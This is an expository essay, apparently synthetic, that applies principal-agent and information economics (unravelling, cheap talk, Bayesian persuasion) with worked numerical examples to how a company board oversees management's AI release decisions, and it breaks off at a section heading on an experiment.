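# How compartmentalised information flows affect a principal's oversight of delegated decisions

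## How can a principal oversee decisions it has handed to someone else?

Delegation means handing a decision to someone else while remaining answerable for the result. Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that decides on its behalf the agent. A patient delegates to a physician, for example, and a company's board to its chief executive. *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) defines agency as a relationship in which one party acts for another, on its behalf or as its representative, in a particular domain of decisions. Oversight is whatever the principal does to keep the agent's decisions in line with its interests, such as reading reports, refusing a proposal or replacing the agent.

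A principal needs information to oversee an agent's decisions, and the agent usually has more of it. Ross pointed out that this is often why the principal delegated at all, so the advantage that justifies delegation also makes the agent's decisions hard to check. Checking them is harder still when information flows are compartmentalised, which means that information is kept from some of the people who could use it. Companies and governments compartmentalise for many reasons, including secrecy and saving a busy principal's time. Economists have worked out in some detail how such arrangements affect a principal's control, and their results now bear on how the boards of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) oversee decisions about safety.

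### What the principal cannot see

In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) distinguished hidden action from hidden information. In hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, typically how hard or how carefully he works. The principal sees the outcome, but luck also affects it, so a bad result does not prove that the agent was lazy. Arrow's leading example is a patient who cannot tell whether the physician is as diligent as possible. In hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see what the agent decides and still not know whether it was the right decision. Arrow's example is a central planning office whose factory managers know their plants' capacity and have reason to understate it, since a modest target is easier to meet. A board faces both problems when its directors have neither watched the engineers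 test a product nor seen the results.

Much of the early theory tried to solve this problem through pay. According to the popular account of the economics Nobel Prize (2016), Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed separately in 1979 that an optimal contract ties the agent's pay to every outcome that could provide information about his actions. Arrow questioned how widely such formulas apply. He observed that real contracts are much simpler than the theory recommends, that physicians' fees hardly depend on whether the patient recovers, and that superiors judge executives on criteria that nobody could have written down beforehand. Where a pay formula is inadequate, the principal has to judge the decisions themselves.

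### The right to decide and control over the decision

A principal may keep the right to decide and still have little influence over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called this right formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. Boards and their managers are one of their examples. In their model, several possible projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one would seriously harm the principal. The agent investigates and, with probability $e$, learns what every project would yield. The principal also investigates, which takes time and effort $g_P(E)$, and succeeds with probability $E$. The agent then decides how much of his findings to share with the principal, who chooses a project or none.

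A principal who has learned the payoffs picks its own favourite, worth $B$. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes the project he likes best, which is worth $\alpha B$ to the principal on average. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests coincide. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The middle term explains why principals so rarely overrule. An uninformed principal can pick a project blindly and risk the harmful one, do nothing and get zero, or accept a proposal that is worth something on average. Accepting is the best of these, even though the principal knows that the agent chose the project to suit himself. Suppose, for illustration, that the principal finds out the facts 20 per cent of the time and the agent 90 per cent. The agent's proposal then goes through in 72 cases out of 100, the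 principal's own judgement settles 20, and in the other 8 neither knows enough to propose anything. The principal still has the right to decide in those 72 cases, but it does best by accepting the proposal.

Several ordinary conditions shift real authority further towards the agent. A principal with too many matters to supervise learns less about each. Urgency works the same way, since every week of checking is a week of lost sales, and for a product with a short life Aghion and Tirole found that the principal checks only cursorily. Sharing the gains among several owners can weaken each one's reason to investigate. Timing matters too: directors who wait for the annual report to arrive before taking an interest, they remarked, usually have to approve it. (More checking is not free of side effects in the model, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him makes less effort to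 find good projects.)

The conclusion that an ignorant principal simply agrees depends on the assumption that the agent's average proposal beats doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole relaxed this assumption in a footnote. Suppose the agent might propose something harmful and holds hard evidence, meaning information he can withhold but not forge. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. Formal authority is worth much more in this case, which is the closest to a decision about a dangerous product.

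### Filtering, restricted channels and excluded advisers

Compartmentalisation can affect the principal in three ways. In filtering, the agent chooses which available information to pass on, as when a chief executive has ten test reports and gives the board only the seven favourable ones. A restricted channel is a rule or habit that lets information reach the principal only by certain routes or only in part, such as a company rule that engineers may address the board only through the chief executive. Information can be lost in such a channel even when everyone along it is honest. Exclusion of an adviser means keeping an informed person away from the principal, or keeping information from that person, as when the head of safety is not invited to the meeting at which the directors discuss safety. The usual countermeasure to all three is an independent channel, a route to the principal that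 the agent does not control, such as an outside auditor who reports directly to the board.

### A board decides on a release

A small example makes it possible to put figures on what the principal loses. A board must approve or stop the release of an AI model that is either safe or dangerous. Approving a safe model is worth +1 to the board, approving a dangerous one −4, and stopping either kind 0. These payoffs, like all the probabilities that follow, are illustrations and not estimates of any real risk. If the board thinks that the model is safe with probability $p$, it expects from approval

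$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-4) = 5p - 4,$$

which is at least zero only when $p$ is 0.8 or more. The threshold comes entirely from the payoffs. Were a dangerous release to cost 99 instead of 4, the board would need to be 99 per cent sure.

Suppose a board is initially 90 per cent confident that a routine release, such as a modest update to a familiar model, is safe, but only 60 per cent confident about a novel one. Without more information, it approves the routine release, for an expected payoff of 0.5, and stops the novel one, for a payoff of 0, because approving it would have an expected payoff of −1. With full information, the board would approve every safe model and stop every dangerous one, raising the expected payoffs to 0.9 for the routine release and 0.6 for the novel one. The differences, 0.4 and 0.6, are the most that any report could be worth to the board.

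Better information can make an overseer either more or less cautious. In the routine case, the board gains by catching the one model in ten that it would otherwise have released by mistake. In the novel case, it would otherwise have stopped every model, so it gains by releasing the six in ten that are safe.

Real information falls short of certainty, and Bayes' rule says how far it should move the board. The probability that the board assigns to safety before it sees a piece of evidence is its prior; the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, treat this change in belief as the core of what information is: a signal informs somebody only to the extent that it changes what she believes. Suppose that a test passes 90 per cent of safe models and, by error, 20 per cent of dangerous ones. After a pass,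 the board's posterior for the novel release is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.54}{0.62} \approx 0.87.$$

That clears the threshold, and the board approves. After a fail, the posterior drops to about 0.16, and the board stops the release. Its expected payoff is now 0.54 × 1 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.22, compared with 0 without the test. The test gives a pass 62 per cent of the time and a fail 38 per cent, and the average of the two posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is again 0.6. As Tamuz (2026) sets out in *The Value and Cost of Information*, the expected posterior equals the prior for any signal, so a board cannot expect a test to reassure it on average.

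### Why more information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

The statistician David Blackwell gave the standard account of when one source of information is better than another. If a clerk copies out a model's test results but reverses a random quarter of them, the copy is what later writers call a garbling of the original, because anyone with the original could produce it by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the model. By Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this for problems with two possible states, such as safe and dangerous, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), and gave a more general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

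A lone decision-maker never loses by getting more informative evidence. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) explains that she can always ignore what she has learned and do what she would have done anyway.

The release example shows how much value a garbling can remove. If the clerk's copy records a pass for a novel model, the board's confidence rises only to 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the board stops the release whatever the copy shows. If the copy records a fail for a routine model, the posterior is still just above 0.8, so the board approves the release either way. The copy still carries information, but it has no value to the board because it never changes a decision.

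Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked, because neither is a garbling of the other. For example, a strict test might fail every dangerous model but also half of the safe ones, while a lenient test passes every safe model but also half of the dangerous ones. The board's expected payoffs are as follows.

| What the board sees | Routine release (prior 0.9) | Novel release (prior 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
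| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| The clerk's copy of the test | 0.50 | 0 |
| The original test | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| The strict test | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The lenient test | 0.70 | 0 |
| The truth | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The strict test helps only with novel releases, and the lenient test only with routine ones. An agent who chooses which test the board sees can therefore make a great difference to the board without adding any noise.

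Blackwell's result also requires that the decision-maker maximises expected payoff and knows how the signals are generated. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) stress the second condition in *Value of Partial Information*. The calculation above used the test's error rates. Directors who read "the model passed" without knowing how often dangerous models pass cannot do that calculation, so Blackwell's result does not cover them.

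### Why it can hurt once others react

The guarantee can also fail when other people change their behaviour because of what the decision-maker will know. Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two competing manufacturers. When both choose their output at the same moment, they earn equal profits. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's choice before making its own, and the first firm knows this, the first firm produces more and the second does best by cutting back. For example, if the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16 when they choose at the same time. When the second firm can watch, the first makes 6 units and earns 18, while the second makes 3 and earns 9, so the extra information leaves the second firm worse off. It would like to ignore what it saw and keep producing 4, but once the first firm has made 6,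 doing so would reduce its profit further.

The harm here comes from the rival's anticipation. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objected to the usual analysis of such cases, which compares the equilibria of two different games. He showed that if one places both situations in a single larger game and refines one player's information while everyone else's stays the same, that player cannot end up worse off. On this account, extra knowledge hurts a player only because others know about it and act on that.

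Whether more information helps a player also depends on how closely the players' interests align. *Comparison of Information Structures* notes that more information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) proved in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information* that information has positive value in games where a single outcome is best for everybody. A principal and an agent normally have some interests in common and some opposed, so neither guarantee applies to them.

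*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) describes how cheaper information about an agent's performance can make it harder for the principal to commit to a threat. A principal who knows more has more reason to renegotiate instead of carrying the threat out. The agent foresees this, and his incentives weaken. A board that arranges to see every test result may provoke a similar reaction if its executives start to choose their tests with the directors in mind.

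## What can an overseer infer from what it is not told?

An agent who chooses what to report also reveals something by what he omits. If a board knows that engineers ran ten tests, and management shows it only seven good reports, the directors can guess that the other three tests went badly. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions such inferences make filtering completely ineffective. Economists call this argument unravelling.

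Suppose an evaluation gives each new AI model a safety grade from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. Management knows the grade and can show it to the board or withhold it, but cannot forge it. It wants the board to think as highly of the model as possible. If management never showed the grade, the board would expect a 3. Management would therefore show a 5, because withholding it would make the model look worse. A withheld grade would then be between 1 and 4, which averages 2.5, so management would also show a 4. The average of the withheld grades then falls to 2, so management would show a 3, and then to 1.5, so it would show a 2. Management gains nothing by showing a 1, so the board can infer that a withheld grade is a 1.

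Grossman's example is a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He may leave a box unlabelled but may not label it falsely. Buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have promised at least three. Vague labels don't help him either. Buyers take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, directors who hear that a model passed "at least six" of its ten safety tests should conclude that it failed four. Grossman stressed that buyers need no past experience of the seller, because they can work this out from his motives.

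Milgrom's proof is short. Let $x$ be everything the seller knows, $r(x)$ the report he makes and $\theta$ the quality of the product. The seller could always reveal $x$ in full, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full facts would:

$$E[\theta \mid r(x)] \ge E[\theta \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The buyer's estimate after the report and the estimate that the full facts support both average out to his original expectation of quality, taken over all the facts the seller might know. The same rule makes a board's average posterior equal its prior. If some reports made the buyer too optimistic, others would have to make him too pessimistic, and no seller would choose to make those. Every report must therefore leave the buyer with exactly the estimate that the full facts support.

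If the argument holds, a law that compels sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. A board would likewise need only a rule against false reports, and could let management choose what to show.

### What the argument assumes

In the setting of a board and its management, unravelling depends on several conditions:

- The evidence is hard.
- Management can show the evidence, and the directors can check it, at almost no cost.
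- The directors know that management has the evidence.
- The directors know which way management wants to sway them.
- The directors assume the worst about whatever management holds back, and act on that assumption.

Safety evidence is often hard to explain. Grossman remarked that a doctor might have to teach a patient four years of medicine before the patient could appreciate his research on ulcers. The doctor could instead call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can verify that. When a claim is easy to check but the seller will not guarantee it, buyers treat it as if he had said nothing. A chief executive's statement that a model is "very safe" deserves similar treatment unless he names the tests and the scores.

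Grossman proposed warranties for cases where the facts are too hard to convey. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss does not have to explain his record case by case. A full warranty means customers need not care how likely the product is to fail, and customers take anything less as a sign of poor quality. Warranties would do little to help a board decide on a dangerous release, because no executive could cover the damage from a serious accident.

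An overseer who lacks the time to hear every finding can still infer something about the rest. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of a salesman's findings. He found an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by departing from, in which the salesman reports the most favourable findings that fit into the time available. The buyer expects this, so he assumes that each remaining finding is no better than the worst one he has seen. Similarly, if directors have time for seven of ten test reports and the lowest score among those seven is 80, they should assume that the other three scores are 80 or less. They know less than they would with all ten reports, but management has not misled them.

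They can reason like this only because they know there were ten tests. Milgrom acknowledged that his main result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check each finding and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which the number of findings is uncertain, but did not pursue it.

### When the principal does not know whether evidence exists

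Managers withhold information that they could reveal without harming the business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they would withhold, for example, an earnings forecast that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders are not sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed this case in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the managers know nothing or know something bad, and in equilibrium the managers disclose only part of what they know.

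The safety grades make it possible to see where the unravelling stops. Suppose that the evaluation produces a grade only half the time, and that a management without a grade cannot prove that it has none. The directors would expect a 3 from a model that has no grade. Management still shows a 5, a 4 or a 3, but it now keeps back a 2 or a 1. After silence the directors expect

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 2.6,$$

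which is better than either of the hidden grades and worse than any that management shows. A model with a 1 passes for something close to a 3. Models with no grade suffer for it, because the directors mark them down from 3 to 2.6 on suspicion.

The informed side conceals less as evidence becomes more likely to exist, but it still conceals some. If the evaluation produced a grade nine times out of ten, management would show a 2 and hide only a 1, and the directors would treat silence as a grade of about 1.7. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* concludes that, in general, the informed side always withholds something when the other side is unsure what the informed side knows. It illustrates this with a seller whose product test occasionally comes back inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers cannot distinguish bad results from inconclusive ones.

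An overseer sometimes finds out later that information was withheld. Jung and Kwon described investors who learn bad news from another source, after which managers release information to show that matters are less serious than people fear, revealing that they had kept it back. Directors can look for the same pattern. If a newspaper reports that a model failed badly, and management replies the next morning with a month-old test that shows a milder failure, the board learns that the failure may be less serious than reported and that management had withheld the test.

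### What withheld results cost the board

Take the routine release again, with its prior of 0.9, its payoffs of +1 for a safe model and −4 for a dangerous one, and its approval threshold of 0.8. Suppose that management has conclusive test results with probability $q$, and that these reveal for certain whether the model is safe. Management wants to release everything. It shows every good result and hides every bad one, and the board knows this. After silence, the probability of safety is

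$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.9\,(1-q)}{0.9\,(1-q) + 0.1}.$$

Of 100 such releases, 90 are safe. If $q$ is 0.5, management shows 45 good results and stays silent about the other 55 models. Of those 55, 45 are safe but untested, 5 are dangerous and untested, and 5 are dangerous and management knows it. The probability of safety after silence is 45/55, or about 0.82, which is just enough for the board to approve. The board therefore approves all 100 releases, and its expected payoff is 0.5 per release, the same as if nobody had tested anything. If management had also shown the bad results, the board would have stopped those 5 models and its payoff would have been 0.7 per release.

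If $q$ is 0.6, management shows 54 good results and stays silent about the other 46 models, of which 36 are safe. The probability that one of these 46 is safe is now about 0.78, so a sceptical board stops them all. The board's payoff is 0.54. It would have been 0.74 if management had also shown the bad results, because the board would have known that the remaining 40 models were untested and would have approved them.

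| Probability that results exist | Probability of safety after silence | Board's decision after silence | Payoff if management hides bad results | Payoff if management shows them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Approve | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | Approve | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | Approve | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | Stop | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | Stop | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | Stop | 0.90 | 0.90 |

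The board loses nothing when results never exist, because management has nothing to hide, or when they always exist, because unravelling is then complete. The loss is greatest where $q$ is about 0.56, the point at which the board switches from approving to stopping. Below that point, the directors know that management hides its bad results, but approving is still their best choice because silence usually means that no result exists. Above it, the board no longer releases models that management knows to be dangerous, but it also stops many safe ones.

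Management also loses once the board is suspicious enough to block a release when it hears nothing. With $q$ at 0.6, management gets 54 releases out of 100, whereas disclosing the 6 bad results would have got it 94. It would gladly promise to disclose every result, but if the directors believed the promise and approved whenever they heard nothing, a management with a bad result would gain by withholding it.

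The board could recover the whole loss without seeing any more results if it knew which models had conclusive ones. It would infer that a tested model had failed if no result was reported, and would stop it. Silence about an untested model would leave the board at 0.9, and it would approve that model. With $q$ at either 0.5 or 0.6, a reliable list of completed tests is worth 0.2 to the board, as much as the hidden results themselves. Concealment is easiest where the overseer cannot tell what anyone has tested, so an independent channel that reports only which tests took place and whether they were conclusive can be very valuable.

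Hiding bad results makes no difference for the novel release, which has a prior of 0.6. The board stops that release whether it sees a bad result or no result, so the board's payoff is $0.6q$ either way. In this example, management can therefore gain from concealment only with the routine release, which the board already trusts. If the board approved nothing without evidence, management could not gain from concealment there either, but the board would also stop every safe model that nobody has tested.

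### Whether people are suspicious enough

These calculations assume that the directors draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) uses a laboratory game to test whether people do this. One player, the sender, held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, the receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked players what they believed, to compare the senders' expectations with what the receivers did.

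Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted largely in line with their stated beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough about information that the sender had withheld.

The safety grades illustrate how reading silence too generously keeps concealment going. If the directors treat silence as a 2.5 when they should treat it as a 1, a management with a 2 gains by hiding its grade. Managements with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, and the directors overrate those managements' models by a whole grade on average.

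Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Grossman's buyers need no experience to work out what silence means, because they infer it from the seller's motives. Many real players evidently do not make this inference. But a receiver who repeatedly learns from feedback that silence concealed something bad can come to expect it without following the reasoning.

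In the release example, a board that trusts wrongly loses the most when results are sure to exist. A board that ignores silence and keeps its belief at 0.9 approves every routine release and earns 0.5, whatever the probability $q$ that results exist. If results always exist, a sceptical board would earn 0.9, which is 0.4 more. If $q$ is 0.6, the sceptical board would earn 0.54, so the trusting board loses only 0.04. If $q$ is 0.5, both boards make the same decisions.

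The players in such laboratory games are typically students playing for small sums, whereas directors have professional experience, colleagues to argue with and much more to lose. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how often boards misread silence. But many players got a simple problem wrong, which is good reason to doubt that people automatically become suspicious of silence.

Directors are also likely to get poor feedback. A company makes few major releases, a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for a long time, and a board that stops a release may never find out whether the model was safe. A director with long experience in business may therefore still not know what management's silence about a test usually means.

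Directors can ask questions. If a director asks whether anyone ran a particular test and what it found, management has to answer truthfully, refuse or lie, and a refusal is much harder to mistake for ignorance than silence is. But if management answers "we have no results", the board cannot check this if everything it knows about testing comes from management.

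## How much do reports help when the agent decides what they measure and say?

If a board cannot check the answer "we have no results", that answer is what economists call cheap talk, an unverifiable statement that the speaker can make without direct penalty. Directors hear a lot of it in forecasts, risk assessments and the chief executive's opinion that a model is ready. Management can also influence directors with solid evidence if it decides which tests to run before anyone knows the results. The directors may then be right to believe every report and still gain nothing from it.

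### Why cheap talk stays vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. In equilibrium, the sender tells the receiver only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a board sets the budget for launching a product. The right budget is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million, and only management knows what it is. Management always wants $5 million more than the right amount. If the directors trusted management's figure, management would add $5 million. If they expected this and subtracted $5 million, management would add $10 million, and so on, so exact figures are never credible.

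Rough statements can be credible because management then has to exaggerate by a lot or not at all. Suppose management can say only that a product should get a "small" (up to $13 million), "medium" ($13 million to $47 million) or "large" (above $47 million) amount. The directors respond with the middle of the range, which is about $7 million, $30 million or $73 million. If a product should get $10 million and management would like $15 million, management does better by honestly saying "small", which gets it $8 million less than it wants, than by saying "medium", which gets it $15 million more than it wants.

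The cut-offs have to lie exactly where management is indifferent between two statements. If $b$ is management's bias and $x_i$ a cut-off, both as fractions of $100 million, then management's preferred budget at the cut-off must be halfway between the two budgets on offer:

$$x_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_{i-1}+x_i}{2}+\frac{x_i+x_{i+1}}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad x_{i+1}-x_i = (x_i-x_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

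Each range is $4b$ wider than the one below it, which here is $20 million. The three ranges are about 13, 33 and 53 million dollars wide, adding up to 100 million. A fourth does not fit, because even if the lowest range had no width, the other three would need 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 million.

The ranges widen in the direction management exaggerates. If management wanted the directors to overrate a model's safety, "fairly dangerous" would be quite informative, while "very safe" would cover a wide range of models.

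Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides would choose in advance the equilibrium with the most ranges, and that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct. Communication can also fail completely, because there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver treats every message as meaningless (Valsecchi 2018, *Learning from Experts*). The sender then has no reason to say anything meaningful, so the receiver is right to ignore him. Valsecchi's survey describes several ways to get more out of an expert. For example, the receiver can deal with him repeatedly and check his claims after each round, which gives him a reason to build a reputation for honesty, though this would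 work better for budgets than for rare and dangerous releases.

### Keeping the decision or handing it over

The board could also let management set the budget. To compare the options, let the board's loss be the square of the gap between the actual and the right budget, again in units of $100 million. Without any information, the board would choose $50 million and expect a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With the three ranges it expects

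$$\frac{0.133^3+0.333^3+0.533^3}{12}\approx 0.016.$$

Under delegation, management always spends $5 million too much, for a loss of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is about $29 million without information, $13 million with cheap talk and $5 million with delegation.

The economist Wouter Dessein reached this conclusion for a broader class of cases in 2002, finding that a principal who depends on a slightly biased agent for information does better to give him the decision than to keep it and ask for advice. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) explain why in *Accept or Reject?*. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the principal corrects for the agent's bias, so her decision is right on average, but she loses information. If she delegates, the decision uses all the agent's information but reflects his bias, which leaves her better off as long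 as the bias is small.

A large bias reverses the result, as the budget example shows.

| Management's bias | Ranges it can credibly report | Loss with cheap talk | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| $10 million | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| $20 million | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| $27 million | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| $30 million | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Once the bias reaches $25 million, management can tell the board nothing useful, and above about $29 million the board does better to choose without information than to delegate. Garfagnini and colleagues state as a general rule that delegation is a bad idea whenever cheap talk conveys nothing. The row for $27 million is an exception, because delegating to a management that always overspends by $27 million is still slightly better than choosing without information.

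A spending limit can make delegation worthwhile. If a management with a bias of $30 million may spend any amount up to $70 million, the expected loss falls to 0.054, which is lower than with a blind guess or unlimited delegation.

Two further results favour keeping the decision with the principal. Garfagnini and colleagues cite Ottaviani's finding that cheap talk beats delegation in Crawford and Sobel's model when the principal is unsure how biased the agent is. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. If the decision is delegated to him, he learns which action suits him best and takes it. If he has to persuade the principal instead, she discounts advice based on such information, so in some problems he gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and communication then outperforms delegation. A board that hands over safety decisions may therefore also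 influence which questions the engineers investigate.

### When the board can only approve or stop

A release decision is yes or no, so the agent has no middle ranges to report. Garfagnini and colleagues studied this case using a project that is either good or bad and an agent who gains more than the principal from a good one. They found that cheap talk and delegation lead to the same decisions as long as the agent's recommendation has any influence on the principal. When it has none, the principal does strictly better by keeping the decision.

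In the novel release example, where the prior is 0.6, suppose management sees a score $s$ between 0 and 1. As in one of the paper's own specifications, the probability density of the score is $2s$ for safe models and $2(1-s)$ for dangerous ones, so a safe model is three times as likely as a dangerous one to score 0.75. The board gains 1 from a safe release and loses 4 from a dangerous one, so if it saw the score it would approve at 0.73 or higher. If management also loses 4 from a dangerous release but gains 2 from a safe one, it would recommend release at 0.57 or higher.

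The board would dislike some of these releases if it could see their scores. But management says only "release" for excellent and mediocre scores alike, and following that recommendation is worth 0.11 to the board on average. Seeing the score would be worth 0.16. If management gained more than 3.2 from a safe release, it would recommend so many poor releases that the board would ignore the recommendations and stop every release.

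Management's advice always influences the board on a routine release, which the board would approve without advice. An agent who favours release more than the board does will recommend stopping only when the evidence is very bad, so the board has good reason to agree. In this model, a principal with her own evidence does strictly better by hearing the agent's recommendation and deciding for herself than by delegating.

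If management wanted to release every model, however dangerous, it would recommend release at any score. Its recommendation would then give the board no information, so the board would stop every novel model. Management could change the board's mind only with evidence.

### Persuasion through the choice of test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how a sender would design evidence to influence a rational receiver. The sender chooses how an investigation will work, the receiver sees this choice, and the sender must then report the result truthfully. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's best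 investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed it.

A management that wants release at any price can do the same with a novel model. It commits to a test that clears every safe model and a fraction $x$ of the dangerous ones. The board approves a cleared model if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be safe, so management raises $x$ until

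$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{clear}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4x} = 0.8,$$

which gives $x = 0.375$. Of 100 models, the test clears all 60 safe ones and 15 of the 40 dangerous ones. The board approves these 75 and stops the other 25, which are certainly dangerous. Its expected payoff is 0.60 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0, exactly what it would get by refusing to read any reports and stopping everything.

| Test of the novel release | Models approved | Dangerous models approved | Board's payoff |
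|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Management's best design | 75% | 15% | 0 |
| Passes 90% of safe and 20% of dangerous models | 62% | 8% | 0.22 |
| Perfectly accurate | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |

A cleared model really is 80 per cent likely to be safe, so nobody has lied to the board, and a board with these payoffs is right to approve it. But at 80 per cent the board is indifferent between approving and stopping, so approving leaves it no better off. The test releases 60 safe models that the board would otherwise have stopped, but management cancels out that benefit by also letting through as many dangerous models as the board will tolerate. The board would have gained something if management had let through fewer, and would have stopped every model if it had let through one more.

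Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that both features hold much more widely. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right. When she takes any other action and is uncertain, she is typically indifferent between two actions. They also showed that a sender gains from persuasion only if he could tell her something that would lead to an action he prefers to her default one. Management has nothing like this to tell the board about the routine release, since the board already approves it. Management's best plan is then to commission no test, or only tests that could never change the decision, and the board gets 0.5 instead of the 0.9 it would get with full information.

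Hiding bad results did no harm with the novel release, but when management controls the test's design, the board loses the whole 0.6 that information could have been worth. An auditor who checked whether management had reported every result correctly would find nothing wrong.

### What the result depends on

Kamenica and Gentzkow call their commitment assumption strong, though weaker than it may seem. It fits settings where a sender must announce his study before he begins it. Medical journals, for example, require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol any patients. The sender can even conceal results, provided that the receiver knows which test he chose and can verify what he reports. Because she treats silence as bad news, the outcome is the same as if he had to report everything.

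The board is worse off if management can break its commitment unnoticed. Suppose management retests any model that fails and, if it then passes, reports only the pass. If the errors in the two runs are independent, about 61 per cent of dangerous models now get through instead of 37.5 per cent. Directors who still believe in the announced design approve them, and their expected payoff falls to about −0.38, which is lower than if they had ignored the reports.

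The directors also need to know how the test works. If they treat any pass as good evidence, management has a reason to use a test that no model can fail. The directors would then approve every novel release, for a payoff of −1. If they hear only that a model passed, they have to guess how the test was designed, and their best clue is what management wants. Management's motives matter less when the directors can inspect the design themselves.

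Management has to know how much evidence the board requires. Suppose it thinks the directors are equally likely to value a dangerous release at −4 or at −9. Directors who value it at −4 need to be 80 per cent sure that a model is safe, and those who value it at −9 need to be 90 per cent sure. A test aimed at the 80 per cent threshold would win approval for 75 models in 100, but only if the directors are lenient. A test aimed at 90 per cent wins approval for about 67 in either case, so management chooses that one. If the directors are in fact lenient, they gain 0.33, whereas they would gain nothing if management knew their threshold. A board can therefore benefit from keeping its standard secret.

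The board can also gain from having a third option. A limited release might be worth +0.5 to the board if the model is safe and −1 if it is dangerous, and earn management half as much as a full release. The board would then prefer full release only if it were about 86 per cent sure that the model is safe. The test that is best for management would clear 25 per cent of dangerous models instead of 37.5 per cent, and the board would gain 0.2. The board would never choose the limited release, but having the option would make it harder for management to persuade the board to approve a full one.

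With a continuous range of options, a sender may do best to reveal everything or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who can fund a study to influence a politician's choice of policy. He commissions a study that reveals everything if his own ideal policy moves more than half as much as the best policy does when the facts change, and no study if it moves less than half as much.

An independent source of information helps the board much less if management can adjust its own reports to it. The board is indifferent after a pass, so any further evidence could change its decision. Suppose that an outside auditor catches half of the dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If management did not expect the auditor when it designed its test, the auditor stops 7.5 of the 15 dangerous models that pass in every 100, and the board gains 0.3. But if management knows in advance how good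 the auditor is, it can loosen its test to clear 75 per cent of dangerous models. The auditor stops half of those, 15 get through as before, and the board's payoff is again 0.

### How people behaved in an experiment

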